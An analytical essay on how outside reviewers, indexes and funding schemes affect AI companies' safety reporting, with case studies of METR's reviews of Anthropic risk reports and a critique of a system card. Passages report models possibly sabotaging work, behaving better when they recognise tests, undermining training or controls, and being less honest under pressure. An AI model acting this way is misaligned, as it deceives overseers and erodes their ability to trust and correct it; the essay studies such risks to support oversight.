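The assumption that each reader catches 30% is close to what happens in medicine. For *What errors do peer reviewers detect* (2008), Schroter, Black and colleagues planted nine major and five minor errors in each of three test papers, then sent the papers to 607 reviewers for the medical journal BMJ. The reviewers found an average of 2.58 of the nine major errors in the first paper, 2.71 in the second and 3.0 in the third, or about 29% to 33%.

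If reviewers missed errors at random, three of them would together find about 5.7 of the nine in the first paper. They would probably find fewer, because reviewers tended to notice the same error. In all three papers, they most often caught biased randomisation, a flaw in how the researchers had allocated patients to treatments. More than 60% of the reviewers who rejected a paper spotted it, compared with fewer than 40% of the others. Reviewers were particularly likely to miss errors about the study's context.

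Reviewers in other studies also did poorly. According to *The Peer Review Process*, Godlee, Gale and Martyn planted eight errors in a paper in 1998, and no reviewer found more than five. Reviewers may be even worse at noticing what a paper leaves out. *Four Proposals to Help Improve the Medical Research Literature* cites a study in which reviewers found only a fifth of the reporting deficiencies in a group of clinical trials.

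Training reviewers doesn't help much. Schroter and colleagues randomly assigned reviewers to a face-to-face course, a self-taught package or no training, and the training had only small effects. Cochrane, which summarises medical evidence, reviewed ten studies and found that training may slightly improve error detection. It also found that emails reminding reviewers to use a reporting checklist probably make little or no difference to how complete the published papers are. Reed and colleagues' checklist helped them much more, probably because they had to record a judgement and a reason for every item.

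Peer reviewers fit the work in around their jobs, so someone who chooses to spend two days on a system card may well catch more than 30%. But system cards are much longer than medical papers, and few people know enough about virology, cybersecurity and alignment to judge every chapter.

### Checking a report against a plan

Reviewers find far more when they have something to compare a report with. In *COMPare*, Goldacre, Drysdale and colleagues (2019) checked all 67 clinical trials that five leading medical journals published over six weeks in late 2015. Researchers are supposed to state in advance which outcomes they will measure, such as deaths or days in hospital. The COMPare team compared each published paper with the trial's original plan and noted which outcomes were missing and which ones the researchers had added without saying so.

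The papers correctly reported 76% of the planned primary outcomes and 55% of the secondary ones. They also contained an average of 5.4 undeclared new outcomes each. The team found 756 discrepancies that the journals' editors and peer reviewers had let through. Of the 67 papers, 58 (87%) had problems serious enough to need a correction under reporting guidelines that all five journals were listed as endorsing.

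The team was also very accurate. At least three people checked each trial, and the team published all its coding sheets. Annoyed authors and editors could look through them for mistakes, and they found two in the 756.

Getting anyone to act was much harder. The team sent the journals 58 letters, and the journals published 23 of them after a median delay of 99 days. The New England Journal of Medicine and JAMA rejected every letter. The New England Journal argued that interested readers could compare a paper with its plan themselves, which took the team one to seven hours per trial. Two formal corrections followed, but one only fixed a statement about data sharing, so one paper out of 58 had its outcome reporting formally corrected.

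The other letters may still have helped, since authors may take more care next time if they expect somebody to check. But the team, which had hoped to continue after the six weeks, gave up because of the workload and the rejections. Volunteers who get ignored tend to stop, so the number of reviewers depends partly on whether anyone acts on what they find.

A register of safety tests would give reviewers of AI companies a similar plan. Most companies' frameworks are too vague to provide one. The register would probably help reviewers more than a few extra colleagues would, because checking would then need patience more than expertise.

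### Who finds corporate fraud

Fraud is a better guide than medical papers to the omissions that leave no gap, because the people responsible are trying to hide it. In the cases that Dyck and colleagues studied, employees uncovered 17%, the largest share for any group outside management. In their 2009 manuscript, short sellers, who profit when a share price falls, uncovered 14.5% and industry regulators 13%. These are shares of the 152 cases that someone other than the company's own management or board brought to light.

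Employees and auditors, the only groups that got most of their evidence from inside the company, together found less than 28% of the frauds. People who relied mainly on public information or a regulator's powers found the rest. When frauds with larger fines and settlements were given more weight, the media's share rose from 13% to 24%. Having inside information made a group 15 percentage points more likely to uncover a fraud, but this advantage disappeared for the biggest cases.

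The study covers only frauds that were caught, so it leaves out those that stayed hidden because employees who knew about them kept quiet. Financial fraud also tends to leave traces in a company's accounts, and short sellers can make a lot of money by following them. An unreported safety test leaves fewer traces and offers no comparable profit to whoever finds it. Employees therefore probably matter more for safety reports than the 17% suggests.

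Many employees who know something have good reasons to stay silent. Among whistleblowers who gave their names, 82% said they had been fired, had quit under pressure or had seen their duties change significantly. Rewards seem to help. A whistleblower who reports fraud against the American government can receive 15% to 30% of the money the government recovers. Employees uncovered 41% of the frauds in health care, where such rewards are common, and 14% in other industries.

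In the example of the 100 omissions, suppose employees revealed a quarter of the 40 that outsiders can't see. That would add 10 to the number found, while going from ten independent readers to a thousand would add fewer than two.

### AI systems as readers

AI has made reading documentation very cheap. In *AI Transparency Atlas*, Mamirov, Azmain and Wang (2025) had three language models score the public documentation of 50 AI models on dozens of topics, for less than $3 in total. The companies' documents lost about 74% of the available points on deception by the model, 62% on hallucinations and 58% on child safety.

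At that price, a watchdog could check every new system card on release day, compare it with the last one and list the tests that have disappeared. It could also cover small developers that no human reviewer has time for. *Evaluation Cards* (Reuel, Chim and colleagues, 2026) presents an automated system that tracks 101,843 test results for 5,816 models. For the median test, only 10.7% of the information the researchers looked for was available. In 98.2% of cases, only one organisation had reported a given model's result on a given test. When several organisations had reported results that could be compared, the results differed by more than the researchers' 5% threshold about half the time, which is a good reason to have someone repeat the tests.

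These systems mostly check whether information is present, and a high score can mislead. Anthropic scored about 80% in the study by Mamirov and colleagues. Yet Reed and colleagues had found that the Opus 4 report covered fewer than half of the STREAM items even for its best-documented weapons test. An AI could apply STREAM too, but someone has to write the checklist first.

AI readers have had more trouble with omissions than with mistakes. *LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence* (2026) tested them on clinical notes. One of the better methods, which checked for each expected fact separately, caught 29 of 131 omissions (22%) while raising one false alarm in 47. In *Evidence-Grounded Auditing of Identification Assumptions in Climate-Policy Causal Evaluations* (2026), an AI system caught eight of 11 planted flaws in policy studies, and all three it missed were omissions. For those three, it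 searched for relevant passages, found none and gave no verdict. A version that read each document in full caught all 11, so this weakness seems fixable at a somewhat higher cost.

The number of omissions found also depends on how people combine AI readers. Mamirov and colleagues let their three models vote, which is sensible for scoring but bad for finding omissions. If three independent readers each catch 30% of the visible omissions, together they catch 66%. If an omission counts only when at least two readers flag it, they catch 22%, fewer than one reader alone. Voting does reduce false alarms. Both figures assume independent readers, but copies of the same model will miss most of the same omissions.

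False alarms can use up much of the time that AI saves. When Moshood and colleagues tested claims from the two system cards, automated checks flagged 312 apparent failures, and people confirmed only 19. If each flag takes a person ten minutes to check, checking them all would take 52 hours, or almost three hours for every real failure. A watchdog that published all 312 would have been wrong 94% of the time, which would give companies an excuse to ignore it. *The Anatomy of a Blind Spot* (2026) found that automatically revising work in response to an AI judge's unreliable complaints can make the work worse.

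Better models will probably catch more defects and raise fewer false alarms. But an AI judge also misses defects when the evidence isn't in the material it is given. In the example, a perfect AI reader of the public report would find 60 omissions for a few cents, but it would need the company's internal records to find the other 40.

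## Have AI companies changed their reports after outside criticism?

Spotting an omission does little good unless the company then fills the gap, or at least leaves out less next time. Two organisations have scored the leading AI companies repeatedly, so we can see whether the scores improved. We can also look at what a company did after somebody criticised a particular report.

### Three years of transparency scores

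Researchers at Stanford, Princeton and other universities run the Foundation Model Transparency Index, which measures how much companies disclose about their main AI models. They ask 100 yes-or-no questions about each company and give it a point for every yes. *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) describes the latest edition, in which 34 questions concern what went into the model, such as data and computing power, 30 concern the model itself and 36 concern how people use it. Two researchers score every question separately, and in 2025 they agreed 89% of the time. The team then sends each company its provisional score and gives it a week to respond.

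Only about ten of the questions deal directly with a model's risks and the safeguards built into it, so a company could score well by being open about its data and hardware while publishing a thin safety report.

The companies' average transparency score was 37 in 2023, 58 in 2024 and 40.7 in 2025. *The 2024 Foundation Model Transparency Index* used the same 100 questions as the first edition, so easier questions can't explain that year's rise. But the method had changed from researchers searching for public information themselves to asking every company to write a report for publication. The companies revealed new information on an average of 16.6 questions. Several said how much computing power they had used for training, explained how they enforced their usage rules, or said that they hadn't used human workers to create training data.

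This is fairly good evidence that companies disclose more when somebody asks, though mostly about facts that embarrass nobody.

Contact with the companies also affected scores in 2025. After seeing their provisional scores, the companies clarified, corrected or added to their answers on about 19 questions each, and the average score rose by 9.7 points from about 31. Some of the gain came from companies pointing out things the researchers had missed rather than disclosing anything new.

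At least one gain concerned safety. Sixteen companies had promised the US government to protect their models from theft, but an earlier study found that 11 of them had published nothing about it by the end of 2024. In the 2025 index, eight of 13 companies described their protections, and Wan and colleagues credit the index with prompting some of them to do so.

### Why the average fell

Most of the 17-point fall in 2025 comes from a change in the list of companies in the index, rather than a collapse in openness. The nine companies in both the 2024 and 2025 editions fell by only 5 or 6 points on average, to 49. The other 11 or 12 points come from the change in the list. The four newcomers (Alibaba, DeepSeek, Midjourney and xAI) averaged 21.5, while the five companies that dropped out had averaged a little over 60.

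The questions also got harder. The researchers wrote 55 new ones, changed 36 and kept nine. In earlier editions, a company could earn a point by describing its model's abilities in terms as vague as "text generation". Now it has to list the abilities it specifically trained for.

Nobody can say exactly how much of the remaining 5 or 6 points this explains. But Anthropic and Mistral sent the researchers reports in 2024 but not in 2025, so the researchers had to search for the information themselves. The other seven companies sent reports both times, and their average fell by less than 2 points, even though the questions were harder.

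That small average hides large changes in both directions:

| Company | 2023 score | 2025 score | Change from 2024 to 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| IBM | Not scored | 95 | Up 31 |
| Writer | Not scored | 72 | Up 16 |
| AI21 Labs | 25 | 66 | Down by less than 10 |
| Anthropic | 36 | 46 | Down 5 |
| Google | 40 | 41 | Down 6 |
| Amazon | 12 | 39 | Down 2 |
| OpenAI | 48 | 35 | Down 14 |
| Meta | 54 | 31 | Down 29 |
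| Mistral | Not scored | 18 | Down 37 |

Some companies disclosed less than before. Meta listed the kinds of harmful requests it considered when building Llama 2, but gave no such list for Llama 4 and published no technical report on that model. OpenAI explained in its GPT-4 report how it caught and punished users who broke its rules, but said very little about this in its o3 report. It also stopped naming its provider of computing power.

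Six companies have appeared in all three editions. Their average rose from 36 to 43 over the two years, so they were still somewhat more open than when the index began. Meta and OpenAI scored highest of the six in 2023 and lowest in 2025, while the two that scored lowest in 2023 gained the most. This roughly fits Lyon and Maxwell's model, in which well-regarded companies disclose less under scrutiny and poorly regarded ones disclose more. But companies with low scores have more easy points left to gain, and Meta and OpenAI had commercial reasons to keep more secrets, so I don't count this as much support for the model.

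The index doesn't seem to have a 2026 edition yet, and companies have become less willing to take part, which is a worrying sign. According to Stanford CRFM's *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025), 74% of the companies the researchers contacted in 2024 agreed to send a report, but only 30% did in 2025. One company that declined said its team was too busy. The researchers got their best results by asking companies questions, so they will probably learn less if fewer companies answer.

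### Grades for safety

The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that works to reduce large-scale risks from technology, grades companies on their safety practices as well as their openness. Seven experts grade each company in six areas, and the institute averages the grades. Its *AI Safety Index* (2026), published in July, is easier to compare with the previous edition, from winter 2025, than the transparency index is with its own predecessor, because 35 of the 37 indicators also appeared in the earlier edition.

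| Company | Winter 2025 | July 2026 | July score, out of 4.3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | C+ | C+ | 2.66 |
| OpenAI | C+ | C | 2.28 |
| Google DeepMind | C | C | 2.01 |
| Meta | D | D+ | 1.32 |
| Z.ai | D | D− | 0.88 |
| Alibaba Cloud | D− | D− | 0.87 |
| xAI | D | F | 0.65 |
| DeepSeek | D | F | 0.47 |
| Mistral | Not graded | F | 0.33 |

Of the eight companies with two grades, one received a higher grade the second time, four received a lower one and three stayed the same. A small difference in score can change a grade, though, and OpenAI missed the 2.30 needed for a C+ by only 0.02. The experts also choose their own weights, so a lower grade may partly reflect stricter marking.

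The institute found that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI had published or updated fuller safety frameworks, but also that the first four had weakened or dropped promises to unilaterally pause development if their models became too dangerous. Repeated grading evidently didn't stop them, even though critics can easily notice the loss of such a promise.

The five companies that answered the institute's survey are the five with the highest grades. Answering counts towards the grade, and the answers give the experts more evidence to credit. Similarly, in the transparency index, companies that wrote their own reports averaged 54 points and the others 25. But the companies that cooperate also seem to be more open in general. On six questions that anyone could check without a company's help, those that wrote reports scored 4.6 points and the others 3.5.

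### Reports that came late or not at all

A missing report is the easiest failing to trace. Google published the model card for Gemini 2.5 Pro in April 2025, weeks after releasing the model, and after journalists and governance experts had objected to the card's absence. Google had already said the documents were coming, so the criticism may only have sped up publication.

The critics had less effect on the card's contents, which were thin by Reed and colleagues' checklist. Google later published a separate safety report for Gemini 3 Pro, a real improvement, but by then European rules for the most capable models were also in force.

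OpenAI faced the same complaint that spring about GPT-4.1, and it doesn't seem to have published a system card for the model since. Google had admitted that a report was due, but OpenAI avoided the issue by not counting GPT-4.1 as a frontier model.

### Anthropic's sabotage report

The best-documented changes came from reviewers with access. In February 2026, Anthropic wrote a report on whether Claude Opus 4.6 might sabotage people's work in ways that later lead to a catastrophe. It concluded that the risk was "very low but not negligible". Anthropic asked METR to review the report, as METR had done for an earlier report of this kind in its *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025).

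According to METR's *Review of the Anthropic Sabotage Risk Report* (2026), Anthropic shared its draft with METR on 11 February. METR asked more than two dozen questions and sent back a draft review on 25 February. Six days later it received a revised report, which led it to drop two objections it considered significant and six it considered minor. Six significant and nine minor objections remained.

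The objections that Anthropic resolved were mostly about the report's argument. For example, the first draft argued that Anthropic's models were unlikely to have dangerous goals, but it focused mainly on reinforcement learning, the stage of training in which a model earns rewards for doing tasks well. METR pointed out that such goals could also come from earlier stages. METR also wanted Anthropic to explain more clearly which abilities a model would need to carry out sabotage. It dropped both objections after reading the revised draft.

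Answering several of the remaining objections would have required new experiments. A model may behave better when it recognises a test, and METR wanted Anthropic to investigate how often this happened and how much it changed the results. METR also thought Anthropic had too little evidence about the limits of the model's abilities.

One remaining objection would have been easy to address. The 2025 report stated an assumption that no other major AI developer was using Claude at large scale with weaker safeguards than Anthropic's. The 2026 draft omitted this assumption. METR asked for it to be restored, but the revised draft still left it out.

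Anthropic may have done some new testing for the review. It had scanned its training environments for any that might reward a model for seeking power, but METR wasn't satisfied with the evidence. Anthropic then sent more results, including additional scans, and explained that staff had looked at the 4% of environments where the scan had failed. METR doesn't say whether its questions prompted any of this.

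The review also disclosed information that Anthropic's report had left out. One test measured how well the model could carry out a harmful task during ordinary work without being noticed. Anthropic told METR privately that the experiments had methodological problems and that the published score probably overstated the model's ability to do this.

METR also saw the five passages that Anthropic had blacked out, and agreed that publishing them would do the company some harm and add little to the public's understanding of the risk. But it thought Anthropic could have published some of the information in one of them.

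There are two reasons for caution about this success. Anthropic could have vetoed the whole review, although it only asked for one point to be less revealing. And when METR (2026) published its findings on 12 March, it said it expected Anthropic to make similar changes to the public version, but did not confirm that Anthropic had made them. The public may therefore have gained less than the drafts suggest.

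### Sixteen employees and one missing answer

METR's next review was more critical of Anthropic. It covered the part of the company's February 2026 risk report that argued Opus 4.6 was very unlikely to cause a catastrophe by automating research. Anthropic relied mainly on a survey of 16 employees and reported that none of them believed the model met the company's threshold for replacing an entry-level researcher.

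Five of the 16 had originally given more worrying answers. Three thought the model would probably meet the threshold within three months, with modest improvements to its tools, and two thought it already did. Anthropic followed up with these five people and reported that they had either misunderstood the threshold or, on reflection, thought the model less capable than they had at first.

According to METR's *Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section in the Anthropic Risk Report* (2026), Anthropic then disclosed that one of the five had never directly answered the question. METR said the accurate summary was that 15 people thought the chance was below 50% and one hadn't answered.

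A worse flaw was that the most reassuring answer employees could choose was "unlikely", defined in the survey as a chance below 50%. Someone who thought the chance was 45% would have ticked the same box as someone who thought it was one in a million, so even 16 identical answers couldn't have shown that the risk was very low. Employees also read at the start of the survey that their answers would help rule a danger level in or out, which may have influenced them.

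METR judged Anthropic's evidence inadequate. It still agreed that the risk was very low, but only because of other evidence, such as METR's own tests and months of public use without any credible report of the model automating a dangerous field of research. Readers find this kind of accuracy problem hardest to see, because the conclusion was probably true even though the report didn't support it.

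Anthropic moved more slowly this time. METR sent its objections on 25 March, and the public report was still unchanged on 27 April. When METR (2026) published the review on 8 May, it still expected a correction that would resolve one significant objection and one minor one, but not the main problems with the survey.

Four months later, the system card for Mythos 5.1 still relied mainly on the impressions of Anthropic's staff to rule out automated research. But Anthropic got an outside opinion on the model's research abilities before releasing it, which was more useful than a better-worded survey would have been. Anthropic may have planned to do this even without the criticism.

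### A correction that no reader prompted

The largest known correction to the February report concerned a different section. According to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* (2026), Anthropic disclosed in August that a setting had disabled some of its safeguards on the platforms where contractors rate and test its models. The filters that should block help with biological weapons did not work there for 11 months, until April 2026. The setting also stopped the system from recording suspicious conversations. About 50,000 people had access to the platforms.

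Anthropic used one of its models to search the old conversations. The model flagged 1,197 as high risk, most of which came from the company's own staff or from deliberate safety testing. Employees read the other 62 and found no clear misuse. Anthropic still acknowledged that the February report hadn't considered these platforms at all, and it raised its assessment of the risk at that time from "very low" to "low".

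There is no sign that a critic of the February report prompted this. METR had not reviewed the sections on chemical and biological weapons, and public readers had no way of knowing about the setting. An outsider did help with another problem on the same platforms by telling Anthropic that some contractors had got unauthorised access to its models. Anthropic cut off that access the same day and described the incident in the August report. The outsider had to know about that specific failure, which a careful reading of Anthropic's reports wouldn't have revealed.

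Critics reacted differently to the August report. The Next Web put the missing filters in its headline. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Risk Report*, was grateful that Anthropic had published a lot of alarming information it wasn't obliged to publish, and thought moderately better of the company afterward. If more critics reacted like Mowshowitz, companies would have less reason to hide such failures.

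Anthropic also had one of its own models, Mythos 5, compare the draft with internal records. The model isn't an outside reviewer, but its criticisms are relevant because Anthropic published them. Mythos 5 found that one section was more reassuring than the records justified, and that Anthropic could have published an abstracted version of an incident that it had redacted completely. Anthropic called the criticisms fair and published the report, though it said that two of them deserved more attention than it had had time to give.

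### Complaints with no visible result

Public readers have struggled to get similar corrections. The Norwegian research institute Simula reviewed an Anthropic system card while a US government order kept the two models it covered off the market. *CAISS analysis of Anthropics system card for Fable 5 and Mythos 5* compares the card with four earlier ones from Anthropic and with cards from OpenAI and Google. It found that outsiders couldn't reproduce several of the best results, and that Anthropic had stopped disclosing some details about test questions that had leaked into its training data.

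The Simula researchers' most serious complaint was that Anthropic had reported bad results without emphasis, under a reassuring headline. British government testers had found Mythos 5 about seven times more likely than older models to compromise safety research tasks. The card included this finding, along with weaker performance on self-harm and on attacks that hide instructions in a model's input.

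Anthropic doesn't appear to have responded publicly, though it had corrected mislabelled charts in the same card within two days. Rewriting a headline to admit that safety has got worse would be much more embarrassing than fixing a label. In its next card, Anthropic said plainly that Mythos 5.1 was less honest under pressure than other recent models, but we can't tell whether Simula influenced that.

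Simula found similar problems in the cards of Anthropic's competitors, and judged that Anthropic disclosed more than they did about leaked test questions. Much of the criticism was possible only because Anthropic had published the bad results.

The Midas Project, a watchdog group, accused OpenAI in 2026 of breaking California's SB 53. There is no public sign that the state has acted on that complaint. California sued OpenAI in November, but that lawsuit is about the attack on Hugging Face and relies on older laws.

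### The outcomes side by side

| Outcome | Report | How soon |
|---|---|---|
| Published sooner (possibly) | Model card for Gemini 2.5 Pro | Within weeks of release |
| Text corrected | Draft of the Opus 4.6 sabotage report | 20 days |
| Correction expected | Staff survey in Anthropic's February 2026 risk report | Still waiting after six weeks |
| New tests run (possibly) | Scans of training environments for the sabotage report | About three weeks |
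| No visible change | Missing card for GPT-4.1 | – |
| No visible change | System card for Fable 5 and Mythos 5, after Simula's review | – |
| No visible change | OpenAI's compliance with SB 53, after the Midas Project's complaint | – |
| Less disclosed next time | Meta's Llama 4 and OpenAI's o3, compared with earlier models | By the next transparency index |

Nobody has shown that criticism caused the cuts in the last row. Meta and OpenAI were also becoming more commercial and had more to lose by helping competitors.

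### Other reasons companies change

Law probably explains some of the improvements. The Future of Life Institute notes that companies published fuller safety frameworks as American and European deadlines approached. Wan and colleagues give the example of Google, which added harmful manipulation to its framework after the European code of practice named it a serious risk. Critics had been asking for better frameworks for years, so we can't separate their influence from the law's. Critics also helped write some of the rules, and the transparency index influenced the transparency requirements in the EU's AI Act.

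Customers also influence what companies disclose. In the 2025 transparency index, the four companies that sell mainly to other businesses averaged 68 points, while those that sell to both businesses and the public averaged 30. A bank that builds a product on IBM's model takes on some of the model's risks, so it wants to know how IBM made the model. IBM advertises its models as trustworthy and may have raised its score mainly to please buyers.

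Competition can also make companies more secretive. Google told the researchers that figures on computing power could help rivals work out its methods. Anthropic responded to 27 of the 100 questions with the same sentence about protecting proprietary information. The big American developers that belong to the Frontier Model Forum, an industry group, all scored between 31 and 46. Wan and colleagues suggest that such companies want to avoid a very low rank but gain little from a high one. If so, an index might move a company out of last place but have little effect after that.

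Company culture seems to make a large difference. IBM's and Meta's scores were only 4 points apart in 2024, but 64 points apart a year later, when the same researchers asked both companies the same questions. Anthropic invited METR to review its reports and answered dozens of questions, so it probably cared about such criticism. Its corrections may show how a fairly willing company behaves, and a less willing one might never have let the reviewers in.

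The choice of cases also makes critics look more effective than they are. Critics tend to write about failings that are easy to see, such as a missing model card, which a company can supply with little effort. They also concentrate on companies that publish a lot. Four of the eight rows in the table are about Anthropic, and none is about the Chinese developers that published no safety results for hundreds of models.

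### One reviewer or several

We can't tell from these cases how much difference an additional reviewer makes. There are only a few companies, the laws changed while the critics were working, and there is no similar company without scrutiny to compare them with. There is also no case in which one of METR's competitors was lost by accident, as analysts were when brokerages merged.

These cases suggest that the kind of reviewer matters. A single group with access got eight objections to the sabotage report resolved within three weeks. Public readers probably helped to get a missing card published, but none of the cases shows them getting a company to change a conclusion. Reed and colleagues and Mowshowitz both pointed out that Anthropic hadn't said what score would change its mind about weapons risk, and it still doesn't seem to have done so.

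In March, METR objected to how Anthropic had summarised the staff survey and worried that the follow-up conversations had pressured employees. By its second review, METR had the list of survey questions and more details of those conversations, and it found both the missing answer and the 50% option. METR did both reviews, so the new findings came from more time and better documents.

The missing filters are the best argument for a second reviewer with different expertise. METR says it lacks the relevant expertise in chemical and biological weapons, and it did not review those sections of the February report. A specialist might have asked which platforms the filters covered. But to find the gap, the specialist would have needed permission to check the systems directly, because Anthropic's staff didn't know about it when they wrote the report.

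## What paying for more outside reviewers could achieve

Funders could hire the biology specialist METR lacked, but a company would still have to give that person access. Whether more money would help get that access depends on who pays and on what terms.

### Who pays now

Philanthropy and payments from AI companies fund most of the organisations that assess AI, according to Brundage and colleagues. METR takes no money from AI companies, though they give it a lot of free use of their models. Its listed donors include the Audacious Project, the Pew and Packard foundations, the UK's AI Security Institute and people at the trading firm Jane Street, and it has a small contract with the European AI Office. It no longer accepts donations from AI companies' employees, though its founder, Beth Barnes, was open to them within limits in an older post. Barnes also wrote that soaring pay at AI companies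 made it harder for METR to recruit.

Some of the grants in this field are large. Epoch AI's *Funders* lists $22.7 million in general support from the foundation Coefficient Giving in October 2026 alone, although Epoch AI mostly studies trends in AI rather than checking safety reports. Governments pay too. Brundage and colleagues put the UK institute's funding at £66 million a year, for a staff with more than 100 technical people.

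Critics doubt that this money buys independence. *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation* (Bak-Coleman, 2026) traces links between AI companies, charities in the effective altruism movement and the twelve members of the AI Evaluator Forum, a group of outside evaluators. Billionaires invest in AI companies and fund charities, the charities fund evaluators, and staff move between the companies, charities and evaluators. Bak-Coleman asks how we would feel if the companies were BP and Shell. *Inside the scramble for trusted AI cops* (Curi, 2026) reported that some White House officials and AI executives also consider the evaluators too close to the companies. One lead investigator of the attack on Hugging Face is married to Paul Christiano, who has since joined the board of OpenAI's foundation. METR replied that Christiano joined after the investigation had ended.

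These links don't show that anybody softened a verdict, and METR did find Anthropic's evidence inadequate in May. But Bak-Coleman's point is partly about trust. Under METR's own policy, staff are supposed to consider whether a reasonable outsider would trust an assessment less after learning of their conflicts of interest, and quite a few outsiders evidently do trust it less.

### How many reviewers a report gets

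Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) named three outside evaluators: METR, the biosecurity group SecureBio and the consultancy Accenture. METR gets access like an employee's and will publish its results. A month later, OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* named four: METR, Apollo Research, Goodfire and Transluce.

The OpenAI projects are fairly narrow. According to Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026), six of its staff will spend four months studying whether OpenAI's models try to undermine their own training or controls. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describes a six-week review of the company's alignment tests. Sam Altman had promised "employee level" access, but NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) found the pilot much more restrictive.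 In *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, Mowshowitz (2026) agreed that the pilot falls short of the promise, but was glad that OpenAI had chosen credible partners when nobody was forcing it to.

Nobody counts the reviewers per report. A reasonable guess is that a major report from Anthropic or OpenAI gets three to nine: one to four reviewers with access, each looking at part of it, and two to five public readers who read it thoroughly and publish what they find. Reports from smaller developers often get none.

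Three to nine reviewers is low compared with the numbers in the analyst studies. Losing one analyst made the most difference at companies that had five or fewer, and some difference at those with six to twenty. A single chapter, such as the one on biological weapons, may well have only one qualified reviewer or none.

This is only mildly encouraging for a funder, because the clearest results on the number of analysts concern the analysts' optimism, not the companies' honesty. Analysts also cover a company's whole business for years, so someone who reads one system card over a weekend should have less effect.

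### Grants and levies

A funder can pay for reviews in at least four ways:

| Scheme | Who appoints the reviewer | What the reviewer gains by being harsh or lenient | Must the company answer? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grants to independent readers | The funder | Harsh: attention, and perhaps the next grant. Lenient: a better chance of access or a job | No |
| Pool funded by a levy | A regulator or independent body, ideally at random | Little either way if the fee is flat and somebody checks the work | Yes, if the law behind the levy says so |
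| Bounties for confirmed errors | Nobody; anyone can enter | Harsh: the bounty. Lenient: nothing | Only if the rules require it |
| Industry body | Probably the company, from a certified list | Harsh: a reputation for rigour. Lenient: more work from companies | Undecided |

Grants are the easiest form of funding to start because they need no law or permission. A foundation could pay a virologist to read every chapter on biological weapons. The virologist might still try to please the foundation, so it should pay before the review, regardless of the findings. Several funders are safer than one, since a company could put pressure on a single foundation.

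A company can ignore a grant-funded review, just as medical journals left most of the misreported trials uncorrected. But the grant can pay for the reviewer to keep a public list of unanswered objections and revisit it with each new report.

A levy would separate the reviewer's income from the company under review. Companies would pay into a pool according to their size, and an outside body would assign reviewers and pay them a flat fee, much as the researchers did for factory auditors in Gujarat. Brundage and colleagues think even a small levy could pay for a large expansion of auditing. They don't recommend any one payment model, because there is little evidence on which works best.

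A levy to pay for outside reviewers needs to be required by law. Suppose four companies each volunteer $5 million a year instead. If a reviewer embarrasses one of them and it leaves, the pool loses a quarter of its money, and everyone who works for the pool knows this in advance.

Brundage and colleagues also suggest that insurers could pay. An insurer loses money if it underestimates a risk, so it wants an accurate report rather than a flattering or alarming one. But this incentive stops at the policy's limit. If a policy pays out at most $500 million, the insurer loses the same amount whether an accident does $500 million or $500 billion of damage.

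### Reviewers who profit from finding fault

A bounty pays people only when they find an error. It also attracts people no foundation would have thought to hire, perhaps including some who know which tests a company ran. But the size of the bounty determines which errors people look for. Suppose a reader values their time at $150 an hour, and needs two hours to find a mislabelled chart and 60 to find a missing safety test. That is $300 worth of time for the chart and $9,000 for the test. A flat bounty of $3,000 would produce many reports of mislabelled charts and none of missing tests, so a sensible scheme would pay far more for serious omissions.

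A bounty would also have to discourage guessing. Only about 6% of the failures that automated checks flagged in two system cards were real, but if each correct claim earned $5,000 and submission were free, submitting them all would earn about $300 per claim on average. Requiring a $500 deposit, refunded only if the claim is right, would turn that gain into an average loss of about $170, because claimants would forfeit about $470 per claim on average. Claims would then be worth submitting only if their chance of being right were above 500/5,500, or about 9%, and a larger deposit would raise that threshold.

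Someone independent has to confirm reported errors, because the company has a reason to reject them. When nobody claims a bounty, readers also can't tell whether many people checked the report and found no errors or nobody checked it. Paying reviewers a small fixed fee for a full review, plus bounties for any errors they find, would reduce that problem.

Short sellers already work on these terms, since they can earn money by exposing bad news about a company. American rules used to make short selling harder while a share price was falling. From 2005 to 2007, the US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) lifted those rules for about a third of the roughly 3,000 companies in a broad share index. It ranked the companies by trading volume and picked every third one, which is close to choosing at random.

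Fang, Huang and Karpoff used this pilot in *Short Selling and Earnings Management* (2016). They found that during the pilot, the chosen companies reported smaller discretionary accruals and became less likely to narrowly beat earnings targets. Both measures returned to their earlier levels when the pilot ended. The chosen companies also became more likely to be caught for frauds they had begun before the pilot. If these results are right, the mere prospect of a hostile reader with money at stake led companies to report more truthfully.

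Other researchers dispute these findings. In *The Reg SHO Reanalysis Project*, Black, Desai and colleagues reanalysed the pilot and found little evidence that the chosen companies had changed their accounting. They argued that the original result depended on the choice of sample and methods. Fang, Huang and Karpoff defended their findings in a reply. In *Reusing Natural Experiments*, Heath, Ringgenberg and colleagues pointed out that many teams had searched the same pilot for effects on different outcomes. They adjusted for all those attempts and concluded that many of the published results may be false positives.

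The pilot is therefore weak evidence for bounties. The SEC only removed an obstacle to short selling, so a disappointing result wouldn't show that hostile reviewers are useless. Short sellers can also profit from a false alarm if the share price falls before anyone refutes it. A bounty that pays only for confirmed errors is better designed in that respect.

### A body run by the industry

In *A Framework for Frontier AI and the Dawning of a New Age* (July 2026), Demis Hassabis, who runs Google DeepMind, proposed an American standards body for the most capable models. The industry would provide most of the money, and the board would include independent technical experts and representatives of open-source developers. Companies would at first volunteer their models for review up to 30 days before release. If the tests proved reliable, passing them could become a condition of selling a model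 in the United States. The body would also encourage companies to publish model cards with technical details and help build a supply of outside auditors.

The model for this is FINRA, which regulates American brokerage firms. Those firms fund FINRA, but the SEC supervises it (Deutscher, 2026, *Google DeepMind CEO Demis Hassabis calls for creation of AI standards body*).

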